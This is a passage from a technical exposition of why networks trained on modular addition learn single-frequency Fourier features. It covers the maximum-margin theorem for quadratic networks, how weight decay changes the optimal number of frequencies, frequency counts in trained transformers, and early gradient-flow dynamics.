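Marchetti and colleagues propose invariance as the general mechanism behind Fourier features. Their introduction lists modular arithmetic among the tasks where other researchers have observed these features, but they don't claim to have proved anything about modular addition itself. They name complex-valued weights as a limitation and leave open whether the theory can cover attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different inputs.

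Marchetti's later work on modular addition uses real weights and studies training directly. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), which he co-wrote, says that Fourier features still lack a precise explanation, and lists the connection between symmetry and irreducible representations as one of several partial explanations. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) also credits the earlier theorem with linking Fourier features to the task's symmetry, and analyzes gradient descent to explain which features a network learns and in what order.

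## The theorem that maximum-margin networks use single-frequency neurons

The theorem of Morwani and colleagues applies to the quadratic network itself, with its real weights. It assumes that the network has the largest possible margin, but not that the network is invariant to anything. The margin is the gap between the correct answer's logit and the highest wrong logit on the input pair where this gap is smallest, with the weights scaled to a fixed total size.

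Edelman and colleagues explain the Fourier features by saying that networks tend towards maximum-margin solutions, and that every maximum-margin solution to this task uses Fourier features. Morwani and colleagues prove the second claim for quadratic networks that are wide enough. The first claim rests on older, general results about training, which are weaker.

### Why training might favour a large margin

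Scaling up the weights of any quadratic network that gets every pair right lowers its loss, as it does for the lookup table. Each logit is a sum of products of three weights, so doubling all the weights multiplies every logit by 2³ = 8. The exponent 3 is the network's homogeneity degree. At p = 7, doubling the lookup table's weights cuts its loss from 1.17 to 0.002 without changing any answer (own calculation).

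The logit gap on the worst pair equals the margin times the cube of the weights' size, so a network with eight times the margin of another reaches the same gap with weights half as large (own calculation). This is an advantage if training penalises large weights.

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, turned this idea into a theorem. They add a penalty to the cross-entropy loss, equal to a coefficient λ times some power r of the weights' size. Once the network gets everything right by a wide gap, the total for a quadratic network is roughly

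e^(−margin × size³) + λ · sizeʳ.

The first term favours a large margin and the second favours small weights. As λ approaches zero, the margin of the network with the lowest total approaches the largest margin the architecture allows. This holds for any homogeneous network and any norm, meaning any consistent way of measuring size, as long as the penalty and the margin use the same norm. Since the margin changes continuously with the weights, the minimising weights, scaled to norm 1, also get arbitrarily close to those of maximum-margin networks (own calculation).

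This theorem concerns the global minimum, the lowest point over all weight settings, and gradient descent can fail to reach it. Wei and colleagues prove that a noisy form of gradient descent finds the global minimum in infinitely wide two-layer networks, but only for networks of homogeneity degree 2.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied training without any penalty. They follow a smoothed version of the margin that depends on all the training examples and not only on the worst one. For the quadratic network and a simple exponential loss, it is

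log(1/loss) / size³.

Lyu and Li prove that if the loss ever falls low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, the smoothed margin never decreases from then on under gradient flow. The loss goes to zero, the weights grow without limit, and the smoothed margin and the true margin converge to the same value. Similar results hold for cross-entropy, and for gradient descent with small enough steps when the activation function is smooth, as the square is.

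The weights grow extremely slowly. For homogeneity degree 3, their size grows like the cube root of the logarithm of training time. Doubling the size multiplies that logarithm by eight, so at a constant step size, weights that reach a given size after a thousand steps would need roughly 10²⁴ steps to reach twice that size (own calculation). Lyu and Li sped up their experiments by increasing the step size as the loss fell.

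The smoothed margin rises, but it may not reach its maximum. Lyu and Li prove that the direction of the weights can only settle at a stationary point of the margin problem, where no small change of direction improves the margin to first order. Such a point need not be a maximum, and Lyu and Li note that gradient descent can easily end at a margin below the global maximum.

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, found that gradient flow may end at a point that is not even a local maximum of the margin. They constructed a training set on which this happens with positive probability for two-layer ReLU networks with random starting weights. Fully connected linear networks, however, always reach the global maximum once they classify every example correctly. These results cover two-class tasks and ReLU or linear neurons, so they leave open how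 the quadratic network behaves.

Training with a very small penalty therefore leads to the maximum margin if it finds the global minimum, and training without a penalty leads at least to a stationary point.

### What the theorem states

Theorem 7 of Morwani and colleagues uses the L2,3 norm for the size of the weights. This norm is the cube root of the sum of the neurons' cubed lengths, where each neuron's length is √(|u|² + |v|² + |w|²).

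Let p be an odd prime, and consider quadratic networks with m ≥ 4(p−1) neurons on all p² input pairs. The largest margin of any such network with L2,3 norm 1 is

√(2/27) / (√p · (p−1)).

Any network with this margin has two properties:

- Each neuron has a frequency k and a scale A such that u(a) = A cos(2πka/p + α), v(b) = A cos(2πkb/p + β) and w(c) = A cos(2πkc/p + γ), with γ = α + β.
- Each frequency from 1 to (p−1)/2 occurs in at least one neuron.

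The first property covers the Fourier basis, the single frequency per neuron, and phase alignment. It also implies that a neuron's three weight vectors have the same norm. It allows A = 0, in which case the neuron contributes nothing to the output.

The theorem requires 24 neurons at p = 7, where the largest margin is 0.017, and 280 neurons at p = 71, where the largest margin is 0.00046 (own calculation). These margins are small only because the norm is fixed at 1, and a trained network with larger weights has much larger logit gaps. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), a study of arithmetic tasks with some wrong labels, restates the theorem's width condition and the two properties above.

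### A ceiling that one network reaches

Finding the largest margin directly is hard because changing the weights can change which input pair has the smallest margin. The proof instead uses an average over input pairs. For any probability distribution over the pairs, a network's smallest margin can't exceed its average margin under that distribution. So the highest average that any network of norm 1 can reach is an upper bound on the margin of every such network.

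If a network's worst-pair margin equals the ceiling, no other network has a larger one. Morwani and colleagues call that network and the distribution that sets the ceiling a certificate pair. The network has the highest average margin under that distribution, and no other distribution gives the network a lower average margin.

The uniform distribution is a natural guess because, under the shift symmetry, no input pair is special. For a given network, it gives the lowest average margin exactly when all p² pairs have the same margin. At p = 7, the proof requires showing that no network of norm 1 has an average margin above 0.017, and then finding one whose margin is 0.017 on each of the 49 pairs.

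### From the whole network to one neuron

Even the average margin is hard to analyze, because it isn't a sum of separate contributions from each neuron. It includes the highest wrong logit, and which wrong answer has that logit depends on all the neurons together.

Morwani and colleagues therefore replace the highest wrong logit with the mean of all p−1 wrong logits and call the result a class-weighted margin. It is never smaller than the true margin, because a mean can't exceed a maximum, so its highest possible average is still an upper bound on the maximum margin. The two margins are equal when all the wrong logits are equal.

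The wave values tabulated earlier for 3 + 5 at p = 7 show how the true gap and the class-weighted gap can differ. With frequency 1 alone, the true gap is 0.38, but the class-weighted gap is 1.17 because the mean wrong score is −0.17. With all three frequencies, all the wrong answers have the same score, so both gaps are 3.5 (own calculation).

The class-weighted margin is a sum over neurons, so each neuron can be studied alone. A neuron of length ℓ contributes ℓ³ times as much as the same neuron scaled to length 1. In a network with L2,3 norm 1, the cubes ℓ³ add up to 1, so the margin is a weighted average of what the neurons would contribute at length 1. It can't exceed the largest contribution that a single neuron of length 1 can make, and it equals that maximum only if every nonzero neuron is a scaled copy of one that attains it.

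Many neurons may be tied for best, and the sum of cubes can be divided among them in any way without changing the total. The proof later needs this freedom to build a network that gives all wrong answers to an input the same score. The freedom exists because the exponent in the L2,3 norm matches the homogeneity degree, which is why the theorem uses this norm instead of the one in ordinary weight decay.

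### Why the best neuron has one frequency

The best neuron comes from the average-margin formula given earlier,

2/((p−1)p²) · Σ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j), summed over j = 1 to p−1.

For real weights, the Fourier coefficients at j and −j have the same size and opposite phases. Adding their two terms together gives

4/((p−1)p²) · Σ |û(j)| |v̂(j)| |ŵ(j)| cos(αⱼ + βⱼ − γⱼ), summed over j = 1 to (p−1)/2,

where αⱼ, βⱼ and γⱼ are the phases of u, v and w at frequency j. The neuron's length depends only on the sizes of its coefficients, so changing the phases costs nothing. The sum is largest when every cosine in it equals 1, which means γⱼ = αⱼ + βⱼ at every frequency that the neuron uses. This is phase alignment. The constant parts of the weights add to the length but not to the sum, so the best neuron has none.

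What remains is how to divide the neuron's length among the frequencies. Let

zⱼ = |û(j)|² + |v̂(j)|² + |ŵ(j)|²

be the budget that the neuron spends on frequency j. For a neuron of length 1, the budgets add up to at most p/2. Within one frequency, the product |û(j)| |v̂(j)| |ŵ(j)| is largest when the three sizes are equal, and it is then (zⱼ/3)^(3/2). The task is now to make the sum of the terms zⱼ^(3/2) as large as possible when the zⱼ have a fixed total Z.

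Each term equals zⱼ times √zⱼ, and √zⱼ is at most √Z. The whole sum is therefore at most Z√Z, and it equals this only when a single frequency has the entire budget. Morwani and colleagues reach the same bound through the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Setting Z = p/2 gives the value in the theorem:

4/((p−1)p²) · (p/6)^(3/2) = √(2/27) / (√p · (p−1)).

Splitting the budget between two frequencies reduces the total contribution because the budget is a sum of squared sizes, while each contribution is a product of three sizes. Halving the budget at a frequency divides each size by √2 and their product by 2√2. Two frequencies with half the budget each therefore contribute about 0.71 of what one would with the full budget. If the contribution were a product of two sizes, halving the budget would halve it, and splitting would not change the total (own calculation).

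With the budget divided evenly over K frequencies, the contribution is 1/√K of the best one. Some uneven divisions are included here for comparison (own calculation):

| How the neuron divides its budget | Contribution relative to the best neuron |
|---|---|
| all on one frequency | 1 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.99 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.89 |
| evenly over two | 0.71 |
| evenly over three (all of them at p = 7) | 0.58 |
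| evenly over 35 (all of them at p = 71) | 0.17 |

The lookup table has a flat spectrum, so it is close to the last row, but it also wastes a small part of its norm on the constant component. Even when u, v and w are rescaled to equal lengths, which gives it the largest margin, that margin is about a sixth of the maximum at p = 71. To reach the same logit gap as a maximum-margin network, it needs an L2,3 norm 1.8 times as large (own calculation).

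The second row matters because trained networks never reach the maximum margin exactly. A trace of a second frequency in a neuron reduces the margin very little. But if a network has 99% of the maximum margin, its neurons must have an average of at least 98% of their budget on their strongest frequency, with each neuron weighted by the cube of its length (own calculation). So a network with a nearly maximal margin must have nearly pure cosines, at least in its larger neurons.

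The same sum shows why a stationary point isn't enough. When a neuron divides its budget evenly between two frequencies, moving a little from one to the other changes its contribution only to second order, so the even split is a stationary point even though it's a poor solution.

This can happen in a whole network. At p = 5 there are only two frequencies, and we can use the four mixtures described earlier to build a network of 32 neurons that each mix both frequencies equally. This network satisfies every first-order condition of Lyu and Li's margin problem, but 16 single-frequency neurons with the same ordinary length in total have twice the margin (own calculation). Lyu and Li's theorem alone therefore doesn't rule out that training ends with mixed neurons. Ruling this out requires showing that training avoids such points, for example by studying gradient descent from small starting weights,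 where the same product of three sizes controls how fast each frequency grows.

### Eight neurons for each frequency

So far the proof gives only an upper bound on the margin. Completing the certificate pair requires a network made of best neurons in which every input pair has the same margin and, for each pair, all the wrong answers have equal logits.

The building block is again the wave cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). Write ω = 2πk/p. By the angle-addition formulas, the wave is a sum of four products, each with one factor for a, one for b and one for c. A pair of neurons with flipped signs, as in the lookup table, computes such a product without the unwanted squares:

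(u(a) + v(b))² w(c) − (u(a) − v(b))² w(c) = 4 u(a) v(b) w(c).

Four products with two neurons each make eight neurons per frequency. In the notation of the theorem, their phases (α, β, γ) are:

| Product | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| cos(ωa) cos(ωb) cos(ωc) | 0°, 0°, 0° | 0°, 180°, 180° |
| −sin(ωa) sin(ωb) cos(ωc) | 90°, −90°, 0° | 90°, 90°, 180° |
| sin(ωa) cos(ωb) sin(ωc) | −90°, 0°, −90° | −90°, 180°, 90° |
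| cos(ωa) sin(ωb) sin(ωc) | 0°, −90°, −90° | 0°, 90°, 90° |

In every case the third phase is the sum of the first two, so all eight are best neurons. Together they compute 4 cos(ω(a + b − c)) with no unwanted terms. Repeating this for all (p−1)/2 frequencies takes 4(p−1) neurons, which explains the width in the theorem. Morwani and colleagues note that the construction is a special case of an earlier one by Andrey Gromov.

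Each cosine is 1 at the right answer, so adding them over all (p−1)/2 frequencies gives (p−1)/2. At a wrong answer the sum is −1/2, although the printed proof mistakenly gives it as 0. The p complex waves of frequencies 0 to p−1 add up to 0 at a wrong answer. The sum in the proof leaves out frequency 0, whose wave is 1, so the other complex waves add up to −1 and the cosines add up to half of that. The earlier table for p = 7 shows these sums as 3 and −0.5.

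The slip doesn't affect the theorem. The proof requires only that the wrong answers tie and that the gap is the same for every input pair, and both are also true with −1/2. Only the corrected value gives the margin stated in the theorem. At p = 7, each of the 24 neurons has a squared length of 3 × 7/2 = 10.5, so the cubed lengths add up to 24 × 10.5^(3/2) ≈ 817. The logit gap is 4 × (3 + 0.5) = 14, so the margin is 14/817 ≈ 0.017, which matches the theorem. With 0 in place of −1/2, the gap would be 12 and the margin 0.015 (own calculation).

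This network reaches the ceiling, so it has the largest possible margin. Every other maximum-margin network must also reach the ceiling, and the earlier argument shows that it can do so only if all the neurons it uses are best neurons. This proves the first property in the theorem. The gap must also be the same for every input pair, and all the wrong answers must tie, because otherwise the class-weighted average would be above the ceiling.

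### Why every frequency appears

The second property in the theorem comes from the tie between wrong answers. Maximizing the class-weighted margin isn't enough to produce it, because every best neuron contributes the same amount whatever its frequency. A network that used only frequency 1 would therefore have the highest possible class-weighted margin, but its true margin would be much lower because wrong answers close to the right one would score almost as well.

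At p = 7, a network that uses one frequency has 32% of the maximum margin. A network that divides its neurons evenly between two frequencies has 69%, and a network needs all three frequencies to reach 100%. At p = 71, a network that uses one frequency has 0.4% (own calculation).

The proof that every nonzero frequency must appear uses the Fourier transform again, this time on the logits. In a maximum-margin network, the logits for a pair (a, b) are equal at all wrong answers and higher at the right one, c = a + b. Subtracting the common value leaves a multiple of a one-hot vector, which contains every nonzero frequency at equal size. A best neuron with frequency k can contribute to the waves in a + b − c only at frequency k, so if no neuron had that frequency, the logits would lack it and could not have this form.

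The argument proves slightly more than the theorem states. The spike contains all the frequencies at equal size, so the cubed lengths of the neurons at each frequency must add up to the same total (own calculation). One frequency can still have a few large neurons and another many small ones.

Morwani and colleagues say that margin maximisation alone fully specifies the learned features, which is true of the shape of each weight vector. But the theorem doesn't fix the number of neurons per frequency, and it leaves two of the three phases in each neuron free as long as the unwanted terms cancel over the whole network. It also doesn't cover networks with fewer than 4(p−1) neurons. The ceiling on the margin still holds for these networks, but they may be unable to reach it, and their best weights might then have a different form.

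### More than two inputs

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the theorem to sums of n residues mod p. Their neurons have one weight vector for each input and raise the total to the nth power instead of squaring it. The homogeneity degree is then n + 1, and the norm changes to match, with each neuron's length raised to the power n + 1. For networks with at least 2^(2n−2) · (p−1) neurons, the largest margin is

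2 · n! / ((2n + 2)^((n+1)/2) · (p−1) · p^((n−1)/2)).

Setting n = 2 recovers the width and margin of Theorem 7. The networks that attain the margin for general n have the same structure as before. Each neuron has one frequency, its output phase is the sum of its n input phases, and every frequency appears.

The advantage of using a single frequency grows with the number of inputs, because a neuron's contribution with n inputs is a product of n + 1 sizes. Dividing the budget evenly between two frequencies gives 0.71 of the best contribution for two inputs, 0.5 for three and 0.35 for four (own calculation). The required width also grows, from 4(p−1) neurons for two inputs to 16(p−1) for three and 64(p−1) for four, although Li and colleagues say that their bound may not be the tightest possible. When they trained a four-input network of this width at p = 47, which is 2,944 neurons, almost all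 the power in each neuron's weights ended up at one frequency.

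## How far the margin theorem describes ordinary training

Morwani and colleagues tested their theorem on sums of two inputs before Li and colleagues trained networks on sums of several. The two-input results closely match the theorem when training uses the penalty it assumes. With ordinary weight decay, which is a different penalty for the quadratic network, using every frequency evenly no longer gives the largest margin.

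### Two networks trained at p = 71

Morwani and colleagues trained a quadratic network and a ReLU network, each with 500 hidden neurons, more than the 280 that the theorem requires at p = 71. They penalised the L2,3 norm of the quadratic network and used ordinary weight decay for the ReLU network, both with a coefficient of 0.0001. They trained each network for 40,000 steps of gradient descent. The step size started at 0.05 and doubled every thousand steps until it reached 51.2 at step 10,000, because the gradients shrink exponentially as the loss falls.

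Before training, the share of power in each neuron's input weights at its strongest frequency varied randomly from neuron to neuron. After training, this share was almost exactly 1 for every neuron in the quadratic network and close to 0.9 for most neurons in the ReLU network. In both networks, the neurons were spread almost evenly over the 35 frequencies, with about 14 neurons for each (own calculation).

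In this run, the margin of the quadratic network, with its weights scaled to L2,3 norm 1, rose towards the theorem's maximum. This is useful evidence because the general results about training allow gradient descent to stop at a stationary point with a lower margin, such as a network of mixed neurons.

The theorem covers only quadratic neurons, so it can't support the ReLU result. The share stays below 1 there, as expected, because a pure cosine isn't the best shape for a ReLU neuron. Suppose the input weights are pure cosines with phases α and β. For large p, the neuron's average activation over all pairs with the same sum c is proportional to |cos(x/2)|, where x = 2πkc/p + α + β. With its mean removed, this curve is the best shape for the output weights, because it matches them to the neuron's activity. It has about 95% of its power at frequency k and 4% at 2k. A similar calculation for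 the input weights gives them an extra component at 3k (own calculation). Components like these would make the weights periodic but slightly jagged, as they are in the trained ReLU network.

### Why the penalty has to match the network

The proof depends on the L2,3 norm, which is an unusual penalty. If one quadratic neuron is replaced with eight copies of half its length, the network computes the same function, because a neuron's output grows with the cube of its length and each copy contributes an eighth of the original output. The sum of cubed lengths, which the L2,3 norm measures, also stays the same. But the sum of squared lengths doubles, because each copy has a quarter of the original squared length (own calculation). Ordinary weight decay therefore penalizes spreading a function over many neurons, while the L2,3 penalty does not.

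The proof needs this indifference to combine neurons of every frequency into a network that reaches the ceiling on the margin. If the norm is the Euclidean norm of all the weights, the average margin is highest when a single neuron has all of the norm. One neuron can't give every input pair the same margin, so no network reaches the ceiling and there is no certificate pair. Morwani and colleagues note that their analysis still gives the best neuron lengths for other norms, but they can build the network they need only when the norm's exponent equals the homogeneity degree.

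For a two-layer ReLU network without biases, the homogeneity degree is 2, and the matching norm is the ordinary Euclidean norm, which weight decay penalizes. Four copies of a ReLU neuron, each with weights half as large, produce the same output as the original and have the same total squared length (own calculation). Weight decay is therefore the natural penalty for the ReLU network, although nobody has worked out its best neuron as the theorem does for the quadratic network. Weight decay doesn't use the matching norm for the quadratic network, so the theorem doesn't determine which weights have the largest margin under weight decay, or even whether each neuron must still have a single frequency.

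### A quadratic network under weight decay

Suppose a quadratic network uses K frequencies, with the theorem's block of eight neurons for each, and that all the neurons have the same length and every cosine in the weights has amplitude A. Each block then adds 4A³cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) to the logits. For a wrong answer d places from the right one, the logit gap is 4A³ times the sum of 1 − cos(2πkd/p) over the K frequencies.

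Each neuron has a squared length of 3pA²/2, so the squared length of the whole network is 12pKA². Dividing the smallest gap by the cube of the network's length gives the margin under weight decay,

4/(12p)^(3/2) · K^(−1/2) · min over d ≠ 0 of the average of 1 − cos(2πkd/p),

where the average runs over the K frequencies (own calculation).

The last factor measures how well the chosen waves separate the right answer from the closest wrong one. It is largest when the network uses every frequency, because all the wrong answers then get the same score. The factor K^(−1/2) shrinks with every added frequency, which favors using fewer. Under the L2,3 norm this factor is missing, so using every frequency is best.

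For example, when the modulus is 73, a set of 18 frequencies scores higher than all 36. The squares mod 73 are the remainders that whole-number squares leave when divided by 73. Since −1 is one of them (27² = 729, which is one less than a multiple of 73), the 36 nonzero squares form pairs k and −k, which give 18 of the 36 frequencies. At any nonzero d, the 18 cosines sum to either (−1 + √73)/4 ≈ 1.89 or (−1 − √73)/4 ≈ −2.39. The smallest average of 1 − cos is therefore 1 − 1.89/18 ≈ 0.895. Multiplying by 18^(−1/2) gives a score of 0.211, compared with 0.169 for all 36 frequencies.

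Smaller sets do better still (all values are own calculations):

| Frequencies used at p = 73 | Smallest average | Score under weight decay | Share of the maximum L2,3 margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 36 | 1.014 | 0.169 | 100% |
| the 18 squares | 0.895 | 0.211 | 88% |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 9, 16, 18, 32, 36 | 0.700 | 0.233 | 69% |
| 1, 3, 8, 9, 24, 27 | 0.618 | 0.252 | 61% |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.4% |

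With six frequencies, the margin under weight decay is about 1.5 times as large as with all 36. To reach the same logit gap, the network with all 36 would need a weight decay penalty about 31% larger than the network with six. One frequency is far too few under either norm.

The number of neurons in each block doesn't affect the comparison, as long as it is the same for every frequency. But the table compares only networks of this form, so a network with unequal neurons or a better choice of frequencies might have a larger margin than any in the table. The calculation proves that using every frequency equally isn't optimal for the quadratic network under weight decay, but it doesn't identify the optimum.

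It also gives a rough idea of how the best number of frequencies, K, grows with p. With randomly chosen frequencies, a number proportional to log p is usually enough to keep the smallest average above ½. Adding more can at most roughly double that average, while K^(−1/2) keeps falling. Among networks of this form, the best K therefore grows at most in proportion to log p (own calculation), whereas the L2,3 theorem requires all (p−1)/2 frequencies.

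For other homogeneity degrees, the factor K^(−1/2) becomes K^(1 − degree/2). At degree 2 the factor is 1 for any K, so weight decay doesn't penalise extra frequencies (own calculation). This fits the even spread of frequencies that Morwani and colleagues found in their ReLU network.

### The few frequencies in transformers

The theorem's second property, that every frequency appears, is where it differs most from trained transformers. The main transformer of Nanda and colleagues relied on five of its 56 frequencies, and they found similarly small numbers when they varied the set-up:

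| Transformers trained with weight decay | Available frequencies | Key frequencies per run |
|---|---|---|
| p = 53, one layer | 26 | 3 or 4 |
| p = 109, one layer | 54 | 4 or 5 |
| p = 113, one layer, 40% to 90% of the table | 56 | 2 to 5 |
| p = 113, two layers | 56 | 3 to 5 |

Later work also finds that trained networks use few frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the number of frequencies grows roughly like the logarithm of the modulus, in both fully connected networks and transformers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) finds a sparse set of frequencies in a network that reads its inputs one after another.

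The transformer at p = 113 had room for all 56 frequencies, so a lack of room doesn't explain why so few were used. At eight neurons per frequency, all 56 would take 448 of its 512 hidden neurons, and a cosine and a sine for each would take 112 of the 128 entries in its internal vectors (own calculation). The transformer trained on 90% of the table still had only four key frequencies, so missing data can't be the whole explanation either.

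The choice of norm could explain them. A signal in a transformer passes through several weight matrices, so the logits grow faster than the square of the weights' size, as they do in the quadratic network. Weight decay might then favour a few strong frequencies over many weak ones. For example, suppose a quadratic network with equal neurons used only the five frequencies that the main transformer relied on (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The closest competitor would be 16 places from the right answer, where 1 − cos averages 0.482 over the five frequencies. This gives a score of 0.216 under weight decay, compared with 0.135 for all 56 frequencies. Under the L2,3 norm, the same five frequencies reach only 48% of the maximum margin (own calculation).

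The link between the margin theorem and ordinary training remains a hypothesis. A transformer's attention contains a softmax, so its logits don't scale as a fixed power of the weights, and its frequencies share weight matrices instead of having separate blocks of neurons. The optimiser also complicates the link, because Nanda and colleagues used AdamW, which shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss. The two kinds of decay aren't interchangeable in practice. Wang and colleagues needed about a thousand times as much weight decay with AdamW to reproduce what they had seen with Adam and a penalty in the loss.

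When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, six transformers had between five and nine key frequencies. Most of the runs with weight decay had fewer, as we would expect if weight decay keeps the number low. But dropout may also increase the number directly, because spare frequencies help a network when the neurons for one frequency are switched off. They suggest this need for redundancy as one cause, along with too little training.

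Wang and colleagues offer a different account of what weight decay does. They trained networks with 2,000 neurons at p = 113, using GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. Most neurons shrank towards zero, but a few grew, and these had most of their power at one frequency. In their analysis, a neuron survives only if one of its frequencies can grow quickly enough from its random starting value to overcome weight decay. The surviving frequencies would then depend on competition between them early in training, not on which set has the largest margin at the end.

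Both accounts can be true, since the race could eliminate many neurons and the margin could affect how the others share the remaining weight. To test the margin account, one could train quadratic networks on the full table, some with the L2,3 penalty and some with ordinary weight decay, and count the frequencies in each network. If the margin account is right, the networks trained with weight decay should end up with fewer frequencies.

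### Networks that add more than two residues

Li and colleagues trained their four-input network at p = 47 on only half of the 4.9 million or so (47⁴) possible inputs. Each neuron had almost all its power at one frequency, and the neurons were spread almost evenly over all 23 frequencies. They found the same pattern with three inputs at p = 97, using 1,536 neurons, and with five inputs at p = 23, using 5,632. They repeated each run with three random seeds. The predicted features therefore appear with three, four and five inputs, and also when the network is trained on only part of the data.

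These runs are weak evidence about ordinary weight decay, because the training objective that Li and colleagues define penalises the matching norm. The mismatch between that norm and the one weight decay penalises would be larger with four inputs than with two. Under weight decay, the factor that penalises extra frequencies would be K^(−3/2) for four inputs, where the homogeneity degree is 5, compared with K^(−1/2) for two. Going from six frequencies to all 23 would cut this factor to about an eighth with four inputs, but only to about half with two (own calculation). If the norm controls the number of frequencies, the effect should be much easier to see in a four-input network.

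Li and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers with 160 attention heads on sums of three, four and five inputs. The attention matrices, which determine how much each input influences the others, showed cosine waves along both dimensions. The evidence for this pattern is only experimental, because the theorem covers networks without attention.

### Conditions that ordinary training doesn't meet

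The theorem also assumes that the network is trained on every input pair. If some pairs are missing, the shift symmetry no longer guarantees that the uniform distribution works in the proof, and the maximum-margin network for the remaining pairs may have different weights. The half-data runs with several inputs suggest that networks can still learn Fourier features when some of the data is missing, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

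The link between training and the maximum margin also assumes a vanishingly small penalty on the weights, but the penalty's strength affects what a network learns. Wang and colleagues trained their GELU networks on 80% of the table, with a tenth of the training labels replaced by random answers. Without weight decay, the network memorised all the training labels and got none of the unseen pairs right. With a weight decay coefficient of 0.0001, it learned the random labels and also generalised. At 0.0005 it generalised without fitting the random labels, and at 0.001 its weights collapsed to zero.

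The restriction to two layers matters more for transformers than the lack of biases. A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum. In the quadratic network, a hidden neuron can already produce the same constant by raising every entry of u by the same amount, because the inputs are one-hot. The constant adds nothing to the neuron's average margin and uses up part of the norm. The theorem therefore still holds if the hidden neurons have biases that count towards their norm, and these biases are zero in a maximum-margin network (own calculation). Biases on the logits are harder to handle, because doubling all the weights then no longer multiplies every logit by eight.

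Optimising each neuron separately, as the proof does, doesn't work with more layers, because later layers combine the neurons' outputs and the best weights for one neuron depend on the others. Morwani and colleagues say their experiments suggest that the results may carry over to other architectures and norms, but their proof covers only polynomial activations and matching norms.

Finally, the theorem describes the global optimum, not the training process. The quadratic network at p = 71 came close to the maximum margin, but its neurons may have settled on single frequencies long before the margin had much influence. Early in training, when the logits are small and the network still gets most answers wrong, gradient descent already makes some frequencies in a neuron grow faster than others.

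## How gradient descent selects one frequency in each neuron

At the start of training, the weights are small and random, and each neuron contains a little of every frequency. He and colleagues track these frequencies early in training, using the quadratic network with one shared input vector (u = v), trained by gradient flow on the full table. In their equations, the frequency with the best starting values in each neuron outgrows the rest. The equations hold only while the network's predictions are still close to uniform, which limits how much of the final pattern they can explain.

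### Each neuron learns alone at first

For each training pair, cross-entropy pushes the right logit up with strength equal to 1 minus its predicted probability, and each wrong logit down with strength equal to its predicted probability. While the weights are small, every answer has a probability of about 1/p, regardless of the weights' exact values. At p = 23, each pair therefore pushes the right logit up with strength of about 22/23 and each wrong logit down with strength of about 1/23.

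One neuron can affect another neuron's gradient only by changing the predicted probabilities, and these hardly change at this stage. Each neuron therefore learns as if the others were absent. He and colleagues bound the error in this approximation. The main part of the gradient grows with the square of the weights, while the error grows at most as m times their fifth power, where m is the number of neurons. For the error to be relatively small, the starting amplitude has to be well below m^(−1/3), which is 0.125 for 512 neurons.

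The same approximation simplifies the loss. On one pair, the cross-entropy loss is the logarithm of the sum of e^logit over all candidates, minus the right logit. For small logits, e^x is about 1 + x and log(1 + x) is about x, so the loss is about log p plus the mean logit minus the right logit. Summing over the table gives

loss ≈ p² log p − Σ (right logit − mean logit), summed over all p² pairs.

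Lowering the loss is therefore the same as raising the average margin, as He and colleagues point out in Remark 5.1. They average over all answers, including the right one, while Morwani and colleagues average over only the wrong ones, but the two margins differ only by a factor of (p−1)/p (own calculation).

The training dynamics and the margin theorem favour the same neurons because both depend on a neuron's average margin. The theorem concerns the neuron that maximises this average at a fixed size, while gradient flow from small weights increases it with no limit on size. But the average does not explain the theorem's claim that every frequency appears. That claim depends on the input pair with the smallest margin, and early training does not respond to that pair in particular.

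### The equations for one frequency

In a single neuron, the frequency-k component of the input weights is A cos(ωa + α) and that of the output weights is B cos(ωc + γ), where ω = 2πk/p and A and B are the amplitudes. The phase mismatch is D = 2α − γ, which is zero when the phases are aligned.

Summed over the table, this frequency adds (p²/2)·A²B cos D to the gap between right and mean logits (own calculation). The other frequencies in the neuron don't enter this term, because unmatched frequencies cancel on the full table. Following the gradient of the term gives the equations of He and colleagues:

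dA/dt = 2pAB cos D

dB/dt = pA² cos D

dD/dt = −p(4B + A²/B) sin D.

The input amplitude grows in proportion to the product of the input and output amplitudes, because the input weights affect the logits only through the output weights. How fast the output amplitude grows depends on A², because the neuron squares its input. The factor cos D is 1 when the phases are aligned, 0 when they are a quarter turn apart, and negative when they are further apart, which makes the frequency shrink.

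In the third equation, the term 4B comes from the rotation of the input phase and A²/B from the rotation of the output phase. The two rotations go in opposite directions, so 2α and γ move towards each other. The minus sign makes D fall when it is between 0° and 180° and rise when it is between −180° and 0°, so D moves towards zero from either side. A mismatch D of exactly 180° doesn't change, but any small deviation from it grows, and a random initialization has zero probability of starting there.

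The main text of He and colleagues prints 4B − A²/B in this equation, but their appendix prints 4B + A²/B. Direct calculation gives the plus sign (own calculation), and the quantities below are conserved only with that sign.

### How growth and alignment are tied together

Two combinations of A, B and D stay constant while these equations hold. One is A² − 2B². Its rate of change is

2A · 2pAB cos D − 4B · pA² cos D = 0.

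As the amplitudes grow, this fixed difference becomes negligible, so A approaches √2 times B whatever the starting values were.

The other constant is A²B sin D. By the first two equations, A²B changes at the rate p(4AB·AB + A⁴) cos D, which equals A²B · p(4B + A²/B) cos D. By the third, sin D changes at the rate −p(4B + A²/B) sin D cos D. The relative rates of change of A²B and sin D are therefore equal and opposite, so their product stays constant.

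This means that a frequency can't grow much without aligning its phases. Suppose both amplitudes start at κ and the output amplitude has since grown by a factor R. The two constants then give

sin D = sin D(0) / (R(2R² − 1)).

When the output amplitude has doubled, the denominator is 14, and a mismatch that started at 60° has shrunk to about 3.5° (own calculation). So alignment is nearly complete while the weights are still small, which is why He and colleagues can study it within the early stage.

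If D starts above 90°, the amplitudes shrink until D reaches 90° and then recover along the same path in reverse. A frequency that starts at 120° loses a few per cent of its amplitude and regains it by the time D has fallen to 60°. From then on, it behaves exactly like a frequency that started at 60°, but with a delay.

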